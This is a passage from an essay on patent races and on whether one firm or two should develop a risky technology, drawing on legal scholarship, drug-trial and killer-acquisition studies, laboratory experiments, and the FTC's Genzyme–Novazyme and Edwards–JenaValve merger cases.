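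Suppose a new steelmaking process costs $100 million to develop. It would save $4 million a year if steelmakers used it today, and the savings grow by 5 percent a year as the industry expands. At an interest rate of 10 percent, waiting a year saves $10 million in interest on the development cost. The best time to develop the process is therefore when the yearly savings reach $10 million, in about 18 years. A firm with a permanent exclusive right would wait until then. Racing firms can't wait that long, so one develops the process after four and a half years, as soon as the future savings are worth $100 million, and the invention yields no net gain.

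Legal scholars call this rent dissipation, because the competitors use up the profit (the "rent") in trying to win it. In 1992 Mark Grady and Jay Alexander used the idea to explain how American courts decide patent cases. On their account, when an invention has obvious room for improvement, too many people will compete wastefully to improve it, so courts give it broad protection. An invention that leaves little to improve doesn't need such protection, and a patent would only encourage a race to be first. The theory is hard to apply because a judge has to guess how much improvement an invention will attract, often before anyone has tried to improve it.

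Barzel proposed granting or auctioning exclusive rights to develop a technology. Kitch prefers patents because they let inventors identify the opportunities, so no official has to define them. In *Patent Auctions*, Abramowicz answers that auctions for whole fields would allow earlier and broader rights than patents do. The government could award the right to the bidder that commits the most money to research or promises the lowest price, which would limit the owner's temptation to leave the technology undeveloped or overcharge. The government would still have to decide when to hold the auction.

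Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, accepts that ending rivalry can make development more efficient, but sees a benefit in the race for the patent. A patent lasts for a fixed time, so one won earlier also expires earlier. The race therefore limits the owner's profits and leaves more of the gain to the public. Duffy compares it to the economist Harold Demsetz's proposal that firms compete for a monopoly franchise, such as a local utility, so that the competition restrains the winner.

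The next table shows the effect in the steel example. It assumes that the owner collects all the savings while its right lasts and that a 20-year patent starts when the firm develops the process. Values are in today's money.

| Arrangement | Process developed after | Value to the firm | Value to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single firm, permanent right | 18 years | $16 million | 0 | $16 million |
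| Race, permanent right | 4.5 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single firm, 20-year patent | 27.5 years | $6.4 million | $7.4 million | $13.8 million |
| Race, 20-year patent | 13.6 years | 0 | $14.9 million | $14.9 million |

A race destroys the whole value of the invention if the right to it is permanent. With a 20-year patent, the race does better than a single firm, which delays the invention to collect royalties when the savings are larger. The profit the racing firms lose is then not wasted, because the public receives it after the patent expires.

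The example makes the race look better by assuming that only the winner pays for development. If a second firm also spent $100 million and lost, the loss would be worth about $26 million in today's money, more than the entire gain. Both Barzel's argument and the example assume it is certain that firms can make the invention.

### Whether rivals develop a technology faster

Merges and Nelson's *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* replied to Kitch in 1990. They accept that rivalry is wasteful but doubt that one owner would do better. A firm that already earns enough may not pursue every profitable improvement unless a competitor threatens it, and firms tend to keep to what they know. Nobody knows in advance which improvements are possible, and experts disagree even about the odds. Merges and Nelson therefore worry that a single owner would do too little research, whereas Kitch worries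 that rivals would do too much.

The owner of a broad patent could in principle license many firms and direct their work. But negotiating a license with each firm is expensive, and Merges and Nelson found no case where an owner successfully coordinated research this way.

Much of their argument relies on history. Thomas Edison received a basic patent on the carbon-filament lamp in 1880, but competitors kept entering the market until a court upheld it in 1891. His company then shut several of them down. Its market share rose from 40 to 75 percent, and the number of new firms entering fell from 26 in 1892 to eight in 1894. The lamp improved more slowly until the patent expired. In arc lighting, where a court read the leading patent narrowly, nearly fifty firms were making equipment at one time.

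In aviation, the Wright brothers and their rival Glenn Curtiss failed to agree on a license and fought in court until the First World War, when the government pressed manufacturers to share their patents. In radio, the Marconi company owned the diode patent and Lee De Forest held the triode patent. Neither would license the other, so for a time nobody used the triode. Transistors developed quickly by comparison. AT&T, which held the original patents, had agreed in an antitrust settlement to stay out of the commercial transistor business, and it licensed the patents cheaply to many companies.

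These cases show that a broad patent can slow a technology down, but they are a weaker test of Kitch's theory than they seem. In several, the owners spent years fighting over whether the patent was valid or how much it covered, so nobody had the secure control Kitch had in mind. Kitch also favored letting firms combine overlapping patents, as the radio companies eventually did by forming RCA. Merges and Nelson reply that nobody could have known beforehand which inventors belonged in the combination. They concede that they looked at only a few cases, which may not be typical.

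They also assume that faster invention is better. A calculation by Nelson and colleagues illustrates why speed might outweigh other losses. If higher prices cost an economy 5 percent of sales, a productivity improvement of 1 percent a year makes up the loss within five years. The calculation excludes the cost of the research that produces the improvement.

Merges and Nelson limit their argument to technologies that advance through many connected improvements. They exclude self-contained inventions, such as the safety razor, where a broad patent does little to block other inventors. Their history is therefore more useful for understanding how a technology develops after the first breakthrough than whether anyone will achieve it. For the jet, it applies to what happens once a firm has the engine.

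### What simultaneous invention shows

If several teams usually reach an invention at about the same time, a patent may reward the winner for something society would soon have had anyway. Mark Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) argues that most inventions happen this way. Lemley reviews histories and surveys of hundreds of important technologies and finds that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. This undermines the usual justification for patents, that they lead to inventions nobody else would have made. Lemley suggests that patents might still be justified if the race makes all the teams work faster.

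Kitch had already noted that multiple inventions are "not rare." He explained that when an advance makes an invention possible, many people notice and begin to search, and those with similar resources finish at about the same time. Luck alone would produce fewer close finishes. For example, if two firms each had a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the second would finish within six months of the first only 22 percent of the time.

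Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, find that patent races are common, especially in information technology, and that winners later do more research on related ideas. This fits Kitch's picture of an owner who develops the prospect, but it doesn't show whether the technology as a whole advances more.

*Publish or Perish* (Parchomovsky 2000) reports that formal disputes over who invented first arose in only 0.1 percent of American patent applications. This figure is a poor measure of how many races there were, because a firm that knows it has lost often won't apply.

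The larger problem with simultaneous invention as evidence is that historians study inventions that exist. When two firms try the same idea and both give up, there is usually no invention to record. The surveys therefore can't show whether a single firm would have persisted longer on a doubtful project. For projects that succeeded, they suggest that the second team mainly saved time or added cost, but they don't show which effect was larger.

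### Rules between one firm and two

Courts and patent offices can affect how many firms develop a technology by changing how broad a patent is. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a claim to all fibrous and textile materials as lamp filaments, because the patent's owners had succeeded only with carbonized paper. Edison had found a suitable bamboo only after long experiments of his own. The ruling left other firms free to look for filaments.

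Patent breadth also affects whether anyone invests in improvements. Suppose an improvement costs 30 to develop and is worth 50, and it can't be sold without permission from the owner of the original patent. If the two firms bargain after the improver has spent its money and split the 50 equally, the improver gets 25 and loses 5, so it won't start unless it can make a deal first. American courts can excuse an improver whose product works on a substantially different principle. Merges and Nelson see this as a remedy for such cases, though courts seldom apply it. *Progress in the Useful Arts* (Cooter and Hacohen, 2020) proposes as a general rule that protection should be strong against firms that use an invention to produce goods and weak against those that use it to innovate.

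The rule for deciding who was first also matters. The United States gave patents to the first inventor until 2013, when it joined the rest of the world in giving them to the first to file. Filing early starts the owner's control sooner, which Kitch would count as a benefit. But Rinehart's *Patents as Escalators* reports that some scholars worry that companies file so early that many inventions remain underdeveloped. In Song and Zhao's engine race, a strict first-to-file rule would probably remove the single firm's advantage.

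American law now gives prior-use rights to firms that used an invention commercially at least a year before someone else applied for the patent. These rights let a firm keep a working factory open, but they also make it safer to keep an invention secret, as in Kim and Poggi's model of an innovation race.

An independent-invention defense would go further by letting any firm use an invention it made without copying, even if it finished after the patent holder. Copyright law already works this way. Stephen Maurer and Suzanne Scotchmer argued in 2002 that patent law should too, as long as inventing something a second time is not much cheaper than inventing it the first time.

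Suppose the first firm spends 40 on an invention that earns a sole seller 100. Two competing sellers would earn 44 each, and three would earn 25 each. If a second firm can also invent the product for 40, the defense lets it do so profitably. The patent holder can prevent the repeated research by selling the rival a license for just under 40. It then earns about 84 from its sales and the license fee, and buyers have two sellers. A third firm would stay out because it would earn only 25. If reinvention costs only 5, however, firms keep entering until there are seven sellers. Even with six license fees, the first inventor earns about 36, which is less than the 40 it spent.

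The condition is harder to meet when it is uncertain whether the invention is feasible. In the engine example, if research costs 0.8 billion dollars a year, a single firm spends about 1.1 billion on average for every engine it finds, because it also pays for the projects that fail. A follower that knows the engine is feasible needs only 0.8 billion. If research costs 0.2 billion a year, the single firm spends 0.36 billion and the follower 0.2 billion. The defense would therefore reduce the reward most where the first inventor took the greatest risk, unless courts refused it to firms that started after hearing of the success.

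In 2010, Vincenzo Denicolò and Luigi Franzoni asked the more general question of whether the winner should take the whole market or share it with a second inventor. With the same numbers, and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, a sole seller earns 100 and prevents sales that would have been worth 50 to society. Two sellers earn 89 in total and prevent sales worth 22. Sharing therefore keeps most of the reward and cuts the loss by more than half, but the second inventor may spend 40 repeating the research.

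### Publishing to block a patent

A firm that is losing a patent race can sometimes keep its rival from winning by publishing its own results. A patent requires a substantial advance over what the public already knows, so any publication raises the standard. In Parchomovsky's example, a firm is developing a chip 10 percent faster than the best one on the market. If a competitor publishes a design that is 5 percent faster, the remaining gap may be too small for the better chip to qualify for a patent. Losing firms can then sell the product without a license, so the race no longer has a single winner.

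Parchomovsky models the race as a dice game. Two drug companies pay a dollar for each roll of a die that is equally likely to show a 1 or a 4, and each may roll up to twice. A company gets a patent worth $20 if it beats the state of the art by at least six points, which takes two 4s. If its rival has five points and publishes them, neither company gets the patent and each earns $8. The next table adds a single firm playing by the same rules.

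| | Single firm | Race without publication | Race with publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful drug | 25% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| Chance of a patent | 25% | 43.75% | 18.75% |
| Average research spending, all firms | $1.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Expected profit, all firms | $3.50 | $5.75 | $4.25 |

Spending rises because a firm that rolls a 1 has a reason to continue even if its rival has rolled a 4. It can no longer win, but it can still prevent the patent by publishing. Buyers gain because the drug more often reaches the market without a monopoly, and other researchers learn of the work sooner. The firms earn less, so some may not start. When one firm is stronger, with a two-thirds chance of rolling a 4, publication cuts its expected profit from $6.11 to $4.16 and raises the weaker firm's from $2.39 to $2.50.

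Two firms are more likely to succeed than one in this game because each firm rolls independently and can roll at most twice. No firm grows more doubtful that the drug is possible, so nothing in the game corresponds to two firms giving up early on the same engine.

In *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000) doubted that firms in second place could often block the leader's patent by publishing their research. American law then favored the first inventor, and a later inventor's publication often came too late to count against the patent. A firm that published early enough to block the leader might still have had a chance of winning, and publishing would have spoiled its own patent. The change to first-to-file has weakened the first objection, because a rival's publication now generally counts if it appears before the application. Parchomovsky had predicted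 that such a change would give firms more time to block each other.

The two articles also disagree about bargaining. A firm that could publish might instead ask the leader to pay it not to. Parchomovsky thinks such deals unlikely, because the leader can't tell which threats are real and paying one firm would attract others. Lichtman and colleagues point out that a firm willing to publish loses nothing by offering to withhold its article, since it can still publish if the talks fail. If the leader pays, the public never sees the article and the benefits of early disclosure are lost.

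Lichtman and colleagues find that leaders also have a reason to publish. A publication may narrow the leader's own future patent, but it makes that patent less attractive to a rival and shows the rival how far behind it is. If the rival quits, the two-firm race becomes single-firm research. In a 2006 model by Talia Bar, a firm instead publishes to prolong the race, so that it has time to catch up with a rival that is close to a patent.

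### Which measure of welfare the scholars use

Song and Zhao's score is the probability of eventual success. They cite Bhattacharya and Ritter's *Innovation and Communication* (1983) and a work by Parchomovsky to show that this score fits the literature in economics and law, but neither citation gives it much support.

Parchomovsky weighs several effects on society: the sales lost to monopoly prices, how early new knowledge becomes public, the incentive to do research, and the money firms spend on it. He concludes that theory can't show whether blocking publications help or harm on balance. He lists a higher chance of success as one advantage of firms combining their research, alongside lower costs and greater speed. The chance of success can't be the standard for his whole argument, because in the dice game it is 43.75 percent with or without publication, so by that measure blocking publications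 would make no difference.

Bhattacharya and Ritter study how much a firm will reveal in its own interest, not which arrangement is best for society. A firm can prove the value of what it knows only by revealing information that also helps its competitors, which makes its knowledge less valuable. The same question arises in an earlier abstract of the work, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980), where a firm issues new shares to pay for an innovation and can't tell investors everything.

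The other scholars in the debate don't rely on the probability of success either. Kitch asks how much innovation society gets from the resources it spends, Merges and Nelson emphasize speed, and Duffy looks at how much of the gain reaches consumers. A legal scholar could accept Song and Zhao's calculations and still prefer two firms for the engine, because the race would be faster or the patent would expire sooner.

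## What data and experiments show

Each real project is assigned to either one firm or two, so no study can observe its chance of success under the other arrangement. A ministry that assigns an engine project to one firm, for example, never learns what two firms would have done.

Comparing projects that have two firms with projects that have one does not show how much the second firm helps, because firms choose what to work on. Suppose that 100 ideas each have a 60 percent chance of success and another 100 have a 20 percent chance. If two firms work on each promising idea and one firm on each doubtful one, the projects with two firms will succeed about three times as often, even if the second firm does nothing to raise the chance of success.

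Small differences are also hard to detect. In Song and Zhao's example with a research cost of 0.8, a single firm's advantage is 4.5 percentage points. Even if a government could randomly assign similar projects to one firm or two, it would need about 1,800 projects under each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap with the usual statistical test.

Economists have tested individual steps in the argument, such as whether firms give up when a rival fails or whether a company that owns two competing projects drops one. Much of the evidence comes from drug development, where companies register their clinical trials and often announce when they stop one.

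### When a rival's drug fails

In the spring of 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, and Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal. NewLink and Bristol-Myers could now each expect a larger share of the market if their drugs worked, but they had less reason to think the drugs would work.

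Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, examines which of these effects is usually stronger, using data on 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. A project is one drug tested against one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and about 16 percent of the projects that enter it lead to an approved drug.

For each project, Krieger records when a rival drug failed and whether the rival aimed at the same disease, used the same biological mechanism, or both. Krieger then compares how often companies dropped a project within two quarters of a rival's failure with how often they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, that had no recent rival failure.

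| What the failed drug had in common with the project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped the project |
|---|---|
| Disease only | −5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Mechanism only | +17% |
| Disease and mechanism | +109% |

Companies drop an average of 1.2 percent of phase II projects per quarter. If that rate doubles for half a year, they drop about five projects in 100 over that time instead of two or three. After a very similar drug fails, the extra dropped projects all come within six months of the news, and Krieger finds no rise before it.

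This is roughly how firms in the benchmark race respond to a rival's failures. Losing a rival does not by itself make them persist longer, which fits the near-zero effect in the first row. But the drug market is not purely winner-take-all. When few other companies were working on a disease, firms became more likely to continue after a rival's drug with a different mechanism failed, presumably because the prize had grown.

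Krieger also finds that companies in phase III, the last stage of trials, do not react when a rival fails in phase II. These companies already have plenty of their own results. The simple models leave this out because they give a rival's failures the same weight as a firm's own.

The main objection is that two similar drugs may fail at about the same time for the same reason. A company that stopped because of its own bad results would then appear to be reacting to its rival's. Krieger repeats the analysis using only the early part of phase II, when most companies do not yet have final results, and leaves out projects close to the end of their own trials. The estimates barely change. Some overlap may remain, since independent boards review interim data and can stop a trial early, but this is unlikely to explain a doubling.

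Krieger estimates that if companies could not learn from each other's failures, they would have dropped 129 fewer drug projects than the 2,550 they did drop. Phase II research would have lasted 1,683 more project-quarters, or 3.7 percent longer, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Krieger points out that this calculation cannot show whether stopping was wise. If some of the abandoned drugs would have worked, patients lost useful treatments, and part of the $2 billion should not count as a saving.

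The calculation also assumes that companies would have started the same projects if rivals' failures had been secret. Krieger's results cast some doubt on this. Where more than five other projects used the same mechanism, companies were about 24 percent more likely to drop a project at any given time. Krieger interprets this as a sign that companies start weaker projects when they expect to learn soon from rivals' trials whether the idea is any good. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, this kind of anticipation cancels the whole benefit of openness. The trial data cannot show whether that happens in practice, because they include only projects that had already reached phase II.

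Firms that want to learn from their rivals may also crowd into the same mechanism. Krieger warns that this can leave society with too little variety in research and suggests subsidizing unusual approaches.

Krieger's study covers only failures that became public. In Akcigit and Liu's theory, firms hide their dead ends, so a rival's silence is a bad sign. Krieger notes that silence may be a good sign in clinical trials, because a company can hardly hide a failed trial. The estimates are therefore little help in judging how much money companies waste by repeating each other's early failures.

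### What happens to a drug when its developer is sold

A company that owns two similar drugs may stop one because they duplicate each other, or because the new drug would take sales from the old one. In the early 2000s, Questcor was the only seller in the United States of a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US antitrust law, accused Questcor of buying the drug to protect its monopoly.

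Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, look for this pattern across the industry. They follow 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. Other companies bought the developers of 22 percent of these projects. In nearly a quarter of those cases, the buyer already had a drug or project with the same mechanism for the same type of disease. The paper calls these overlapping acquisitions.

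Companies reported ending only 14 percent of the projects, so the study uses signs of activity, such as a new patent application or trial registration. It compares activity before and after the sale for projects whose buyer had an overlapping drug and projects whose buyer did not. The two groups were equally active before the sale. Afterwards, the chance of any activity in a given year was about 13.4 percent when the buyer had an overlapping drug, 23 percent lower than the 17.5 percent when it did not.

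Most of this difference comes from projects that ended immediately after the sale. Overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely to show no activity afterward. When Cunningham and colleagues exclude the projects that ended immediately, the two groups no longer differ, so buyers seem to have stopped work on overlapping drugs rather than merely slowed it.

The effect is concentrated where the buyer had the most to lose. It appears when the market had at most about two existing drugs of the same kind, and it is weaker when the patent on the buyer's own drug was about to expire. Deals between companies with overlapping drugs also cluster just below the size at which companies must notify the American antitrust authorities in advance. Of the drugs from deals just below that size, 1.8 percent reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent from deals just above it.

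Cunningham and colleagues test several innocent explanations:

- Buyers may keep the best projects of a company and drop the rest. But the effect is at least as large when the company had only one drug.
- Buyers may want the technology for other drugs. But their later drugs are no more similar in chemical structure to the purchased one than their earlier drugs were.
- Buyers may want the scientists. But only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did filed fewer patents than before.
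- The projects may already have been failing. But activity had not declined before the sale, and buyers did not pay significantly less for overlapping companies where the price was public.

The consultancy Economists Incorporated, in *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, objects that working on a drug is not the same as bringing it to market. A company that already has a similar drug may recognize sooner that the new one won't work, so it could end more projects early and still launch as many drugs as other buyers. This is a reasonable objection to reading the 23 percent as a loss of successful drugs. It explains less well why the effect depends on how many competitors the buyer has and how long its patent will last, since neither should affect how quickly the buyer recognizes a weak drug.

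To estimate how common killer acquisitions are, Cunningham and colleagues assume that some buyers with overlapping drugs always end the project, while the rest behave like buyers without overlap. About 23 percent of the overlapping buyers would have to end the project to lower the group's average rate of activity from 17.5 percent, the rate for buyers without overlap, to 13.4 percent. Overlapping acquisitions are also about 23 percent of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions come to 5.3 percent of the total. If the remaining overlapping buyers behaved like developers that nobody bought, the figure would be 7.4 percent.

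Ending these projects may lower the chance that somebody finds a working drug, depending on how similar the drugs are. Krieger finds that drugs with the same mechanism are rarely close copies, and that small chemical differences can change a drug's effects drastically. A second project with the same mechanism therefore probably adds some chance of success, though less than an independent approach would.

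The estimates also track the drug that changed hands, not the buyer's own research. If a buyer closed one laboratory to spend more on the other, as in Denicolò and Polo's theory, the data would show the same drop in activity on the purchased drug.

Buyers also choose which companies to buy. Cunningham and colleagues want their estimate to include that choice, because a killer acquisition is a decision both to buy a company and to stop its research. Their estimate therefore does not show what would happen if a ministry put two projects under one owner with no existing product to protect.

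The effect on society is also uncertain. The prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new drug companies, which would offset some of the harm. But it may also lead them to develop drugs similar to existing ones, because the owners of those drugs will pay to remove a threat.

In *Ex-post evaluation*, a later study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) looked for individual cases among 6,315 pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018, including licenses and research agreements as well as acquisitions. They could determine the scope of 3,193 deals from public information, and 240 of these involved drug projects that could replace each other. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma*, 183 of the 240 involved or led to the end of at least one overlapping project. In 89 cases, Buccirossi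 and colleagues found no clear technical or safety reason why a project ended.

If all 89 deals were killer acquisitions, they would make up about 3 percent of the deals with known scope, roughly half of Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. The two figures are not directly comparable because the Commission's study counts more types of deal. Most drug projects end without approval even when nobody buys the developer, and companies don't always explain why. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that public sources alone are usually not enough to show whether a deal was a killer acquisition, and that investigators need the companies' internal documents.

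An earlier study for the Commission, by Informa Pharma Consulting and Szücs, supports the main pattern. It found that a project was more likely to end if it overlapped with one of the buyer's projects for the same disease. It also found no sign that acquisitions speed up development, although the industry often argues that they do.

### Races in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers set the rules and know exactly what each arrangement could have achieved. Hoelzemann and Klein used such an experiment to study free-riding in *Bandits in the lab*. Their participants faced a version of Keller and colleagues' problem and left some of the costly trials to others, which is consistent with free-riding.

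Participants in the experiment did not follow the pattern of the theory's best equilibrium. They switched back and forth between the options instead of stopping once their belief had fallen far enough. Sometimes one person carried on alone while the others watched, much like the firms that take turns in the theory. Because nobody in this game loses from another player's success, the experiment does not test a winner-take-all race.

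In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 participants play 470 winner-take-all races in pairs. In each round, a player chose no effort, low effort or high effort, which cost 0, 0.2 or 0.8 and brought 0, 1 or 2 points of knowledge. If both players made some effort, each gained an extra point. The extra point represents absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use a rival's knowledge, which requires doing research of its own. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, and the players shared it if they both reached 16 in the same round.

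We can calculate from the rules what one firm or two would achieve. The table shows races in which everyone starts with no knowledge.

| | Rounds needed | Total cost | Prize minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone, low effort | 16 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Two players cooperating, low effort | 8 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Two rivals, as theory predicts | 6 | 9.6 | 10.4 |

Two rivals who start level should both work at full effort. Compared with cooperation, this triples the cost and saves two rounds. In the experiment, pairs lost an average of 27 percent of the best possible total, or about 4.6 out of 16.8, which is less than the 38 percent the theory predicts. The loss was smaller partly because one player often pulled ahead and effort then fell.

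The theory also predicts that a player two or more points behind quits at once while the leader continues at low effort, much as in the model in which a small head start is enough to drive a rival out. But participants usually gave up only when they were at least five points behind. Those two points behind made a high effort 61 percent of the time and no effort only 21 percent of the time, while those two points ahead made a high effort 73 percent of the time.

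Persisting rarely helped followers, because players who began as leaders won about 95 percent of the time, and most of the followers' spending was duplication. When one player began two points ahead and the finish was far away, the pair fell 20 percent short of the best possible total, although the theory predicts no loss. Participants' choices moved closer to the theory's predictions as they gained experience, which suggests that some of the excess effort came from inexperience. A company that has run many research projects might therefore quit sooner when it is behind.

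The effect of absorbing a rival's knowledge is less clear. Kassab and Xie find that players made more effort after a round in which they had received the extra point, and conclude that spillovers encourage investment. But players received the point only if both had made an effort in that round, and someone who worked in one round is likely to work in the next anyway. Every race included the extra point, so the experiment has no comparison group without spillovers.

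Other laboratory races have given different results. Kassab and Xie mention an experiment, published by Zizzo in 2002, in which progress depended partly on luck and the leaders did not invest more than the followers. Luck may have given the followers a reason to continue, as it does in the theory of races in stages.

In Kassab and Xie's races, effort always brings knowledge, so everyone knows that the invention is possible. The prize went unclaimed in only five of the 470 races, each time because both players had stopped working. The experiment can therefore show the cost of rivalry but not whether two firms give up on a doubtful project sooner than one. It also places no value on speed, which is the main advantage of a race.

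A direct test would give the same uncertain project to single players and to pairs, and let the pairs hide their successes. It would need 1,800 trials per arrangement at a research cost of 0.8, but only about 530 at a cost of 0.9, where Song and Zhao's model predicts a wider gap between the two arrangements.

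## Real decisions between one developer and two

Authorities have to decide without such a test, one project at a time. According to official records, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) twice had to judge whether one company could own both leading programs for a disease. NASA needed a new way to carry astronauts and chose to pay two companies for the same job.

### Genzyme and Novazyme

Pompe disease is a rare inherited illness in which the body lacks an enzyme, so a stored sugar builds up and destroys the muscles. It often kills infants, and in 2001 there was no treatment. Genzyme, a biotechnology company with 5,200 employees, and Novazyme, a startup with about 80 employees and no products on the market, were both developing a replacement enzyme. Genzyme bought Novazyme in September 2001 for about $120 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the merger and closed the case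 in January 2004 by a vote of three to one. The FTC (2004) told Genzyme that closing the case did not mean it had found the merger lawful.

Genzyme and Novazyme both wanted to supply the missing enzyme, but Novazyme altered its version so that patients' cells would absorb more of it. Genzyme had also backed two other versions through joint ventures, but gave up on both because it couldn't produce them on a commercial scale.

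American law gives the first approved drug for a rare disease seven years without competition, unless a rival proves that its own drug is superior. Muris (2004), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy J. Muris*, argued that despite this reward for being first, Genzyme and Novazyme weren't racing, because neither believed that spending more would noticeably raise its chance of finishing first. Genzyme expected its own enzyme to be the quickest to develop, while Novazyme's strength was a better product later on. Each would have worked at much the same pace whatever the other did.

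Muris, then the FTC's chairman, judged the merger mainly by how soon the first effective treatment would reach patients in sufficient quantity. He gave Genzyme's enzyme about a 75 percent chance of success and thought Novazyme's may have had a 20 percent chance when the companies merged. If the two outcomes are independent, 100 such cases divide as follows.

| | Novazyme's enzyme works | Novazyme's enzyme fails |
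|---|---|---|
| Genzyme's enzyme works | 15 | 60 |
| Genzyme's enzyme fails | 5 | 20 |

In the bottom row, the merged company has a strong incentive to develop Novazyme's enzyme quickly, and Muris thought that the merger had sped it up. In the top row, the company might delay a second drug that would take sales from its first. It might even wait seven years and then get another seven years of protection. A faster Novazyme program would bring the first treatment sooner in five cases out of 100, while a delay would hold back a second treatment in 15. Muris's conclusion depends on giving the first treatment far more weight than the second and on thinking a delay unlikely.

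The estimates also come from different dates. Both programs were still in preclinical testing at the time of the merger, but by 2004 Genzyme's enzyme was in its decisive human trials. If each program had a 20 percent chance of success at the time of the merger, the second program raised the chance of at least one treatment from 20 to 36 percent. With the 2004 estimate for Genzyme's program, the second program raised that chance only from 75 to 80 percent.

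Before the merger, the companies could see each other's announcements but could not test each other's enzymes. Afterwards, Genzyme compared all four versions in the laboratory. According to Muris, this helped the Novazyme program avoid dead ends, the kind of saving Akcigit and Liu's model predicts when rivals stop hiding their failures.

As evidence that Genzyme didn't intend a delay, Muris pointed out that it had promised Novazyme's former shareholders $87.5 million if two products using the technology won approval in time. It had also put its Pompe work under Novazyme's chief executive, John Crowley, who had two children with the disease.

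Thompson (2004), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson*, replied that the $87.5 million gave Genzyme a reason to miss the deadlines, and that Crowley had left after about a year. Thompson thought the companies had been racing. He argued that even if Genzyme expected to finish first, it would have wanted the longest possible lead, because patients who did well on its drug would be reluctant to switch. Muris found that reluctance hard to believe, because the disease is often fatal, patients are well informed, and the rival drug had to be clearly better.

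Muris and Thompson also disagreed about what had happened since the merger. Before it, Novazyme had expected to start human trials by the end of 2001. Genzyme first projected a launch in 2005, then moved it to between 2009 and 2011. Thompson thought Genzyme could now postpone its only rival's product whenever it liked. Muris attributed the delay to ordinary scientific trouble, since Genzyme had also raised its estimate of the remaining cost from $75–100 million to $100–125 million. Thompson conceded that the evidence couldn't show whether Genzyme had slowed the work.

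Thompson's strongest argument was that Novazyme could have joined a different biotechnology company or formed a narrower research partnership with Genzyme, and that either might have brought the same help without ending the rivalry. Muris answered that the merger's benefits were real, while those of a partnership that never existed were guesses. This is a fair way to handle evidence, but it favors any merger that has already gone through.

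The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first treatment, Genzyme's own enzyme Myozyme, in 2006, but supply was a problem. Genzyme (2008) reported that the FDA regarded the enzyme made in its 2,000-liter tanks as a different product from the enzyme made in its 160-liter tanks. The agency again withheld approval of the larger-scale version in March 2009 (Young, 2009, *Genzyme Tumbles on FDA Lumizyme News*) and granted it in 2010. Sanofi, Genzyme's new owner, did not bring a second drug to American patients until 2021. That drug was designed to bind better to the cell receptor that Novazyme had targeted.

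Muris's main prediction therefore came true, and Thompson's worry about the second drug looks reasonable in hindsight. Neither outcome settles the argument, because an independent Novazyme might have beaten the 2021 date by years or run out of money after the setbacks of 2002.

### Edwards and JenaValve

In aortic regurgitation, a heart valve fails to close and blood flows backward. More than 100,000 Americans have a severe form with symptoms, and nearly one in four dies within a year if untreated. By the time of the trial, the FDA had approved only one treatment, open-heart surgery, which is too dangerous for many patients. Two startups, JenaValve and JC Medical, were testing replacement valves that a doctor can insert through a small cut in the groin.

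Edwards Lifesciences, a large maker of heart valves, agreed to buy both JC Medical and JenaValve within two days in July 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) describes the deals. Edwards paid $115 million for JC Medical, a little below the $119.5 million at which it would have had to notify the authorities, and separately invested $25 million in JC Medical's parent company. It agreed to pay up to $945 million for JenaValve, of which $445 million depended on later approvals and sales. JenaValve learned of the JC Medical purchase only afterwards, and its chief executive said the company would probably have refused the deal if it had known.

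In August 2025, the FTC sued to stop the JenaValve purchase. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked it on January 9, 2026, after a six-day hearing (Arnold & Porter, 2026). According to Weil's *FTC's first successful judicial challenge to a pipeline-to-pipeline merger*, the FTC had never before persuaded a court to block a merger because of overlapping products still years from approval.

JC Medical's J-Valve and JenaValve's Trilogy were much alike. Both had self-expanding metal frames and clipped onto the patient's own valve. They differed in how they gripped it, in the animal tissue they used and in size. The J-Valve fitted a wider range of patients.

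The rivals could also see much of each other's work. They presented results at the same conferences and recruited some of the same hospitals for their trials. In May 2023, JenaValve's chief medical officer sent the chief executive eighteen points about J-Valve's early results. JC Medical studied Trilogy's results and concluded that its own results had to match or beat them.

Much of the FTC's case came from company documents showing each firm reacting to the other. JenaValve told its board in March 2024 that it had to speed up work on a larger valve because J-Valve already had one. In a presentation that month, it cited J-Valve four times as a reason to speed up a new trial in patients at lower surgical risk. JC Medical gave its valve to one hospital for free, at least at first, and the hospital stayed out of a study of Trilogy partly because of Trilogy's price.

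These documents are better evidence of a race than anything in the Genzyme case, but they show plans to hurry, not that any time was saved. At the time of the hearing, JenaValve's larger valve was still two or three years from launch, and the FTC's economist had not tried to measure how much research the rivalry produced. The rivalry could also slow research. A doctor who had run one of the trials testified that two competing trials in one hospital divide the eligible patients and can delay both. This effect was probably small, because only about 5 percent of suitable hospitals were taking part in the companies' current trials.

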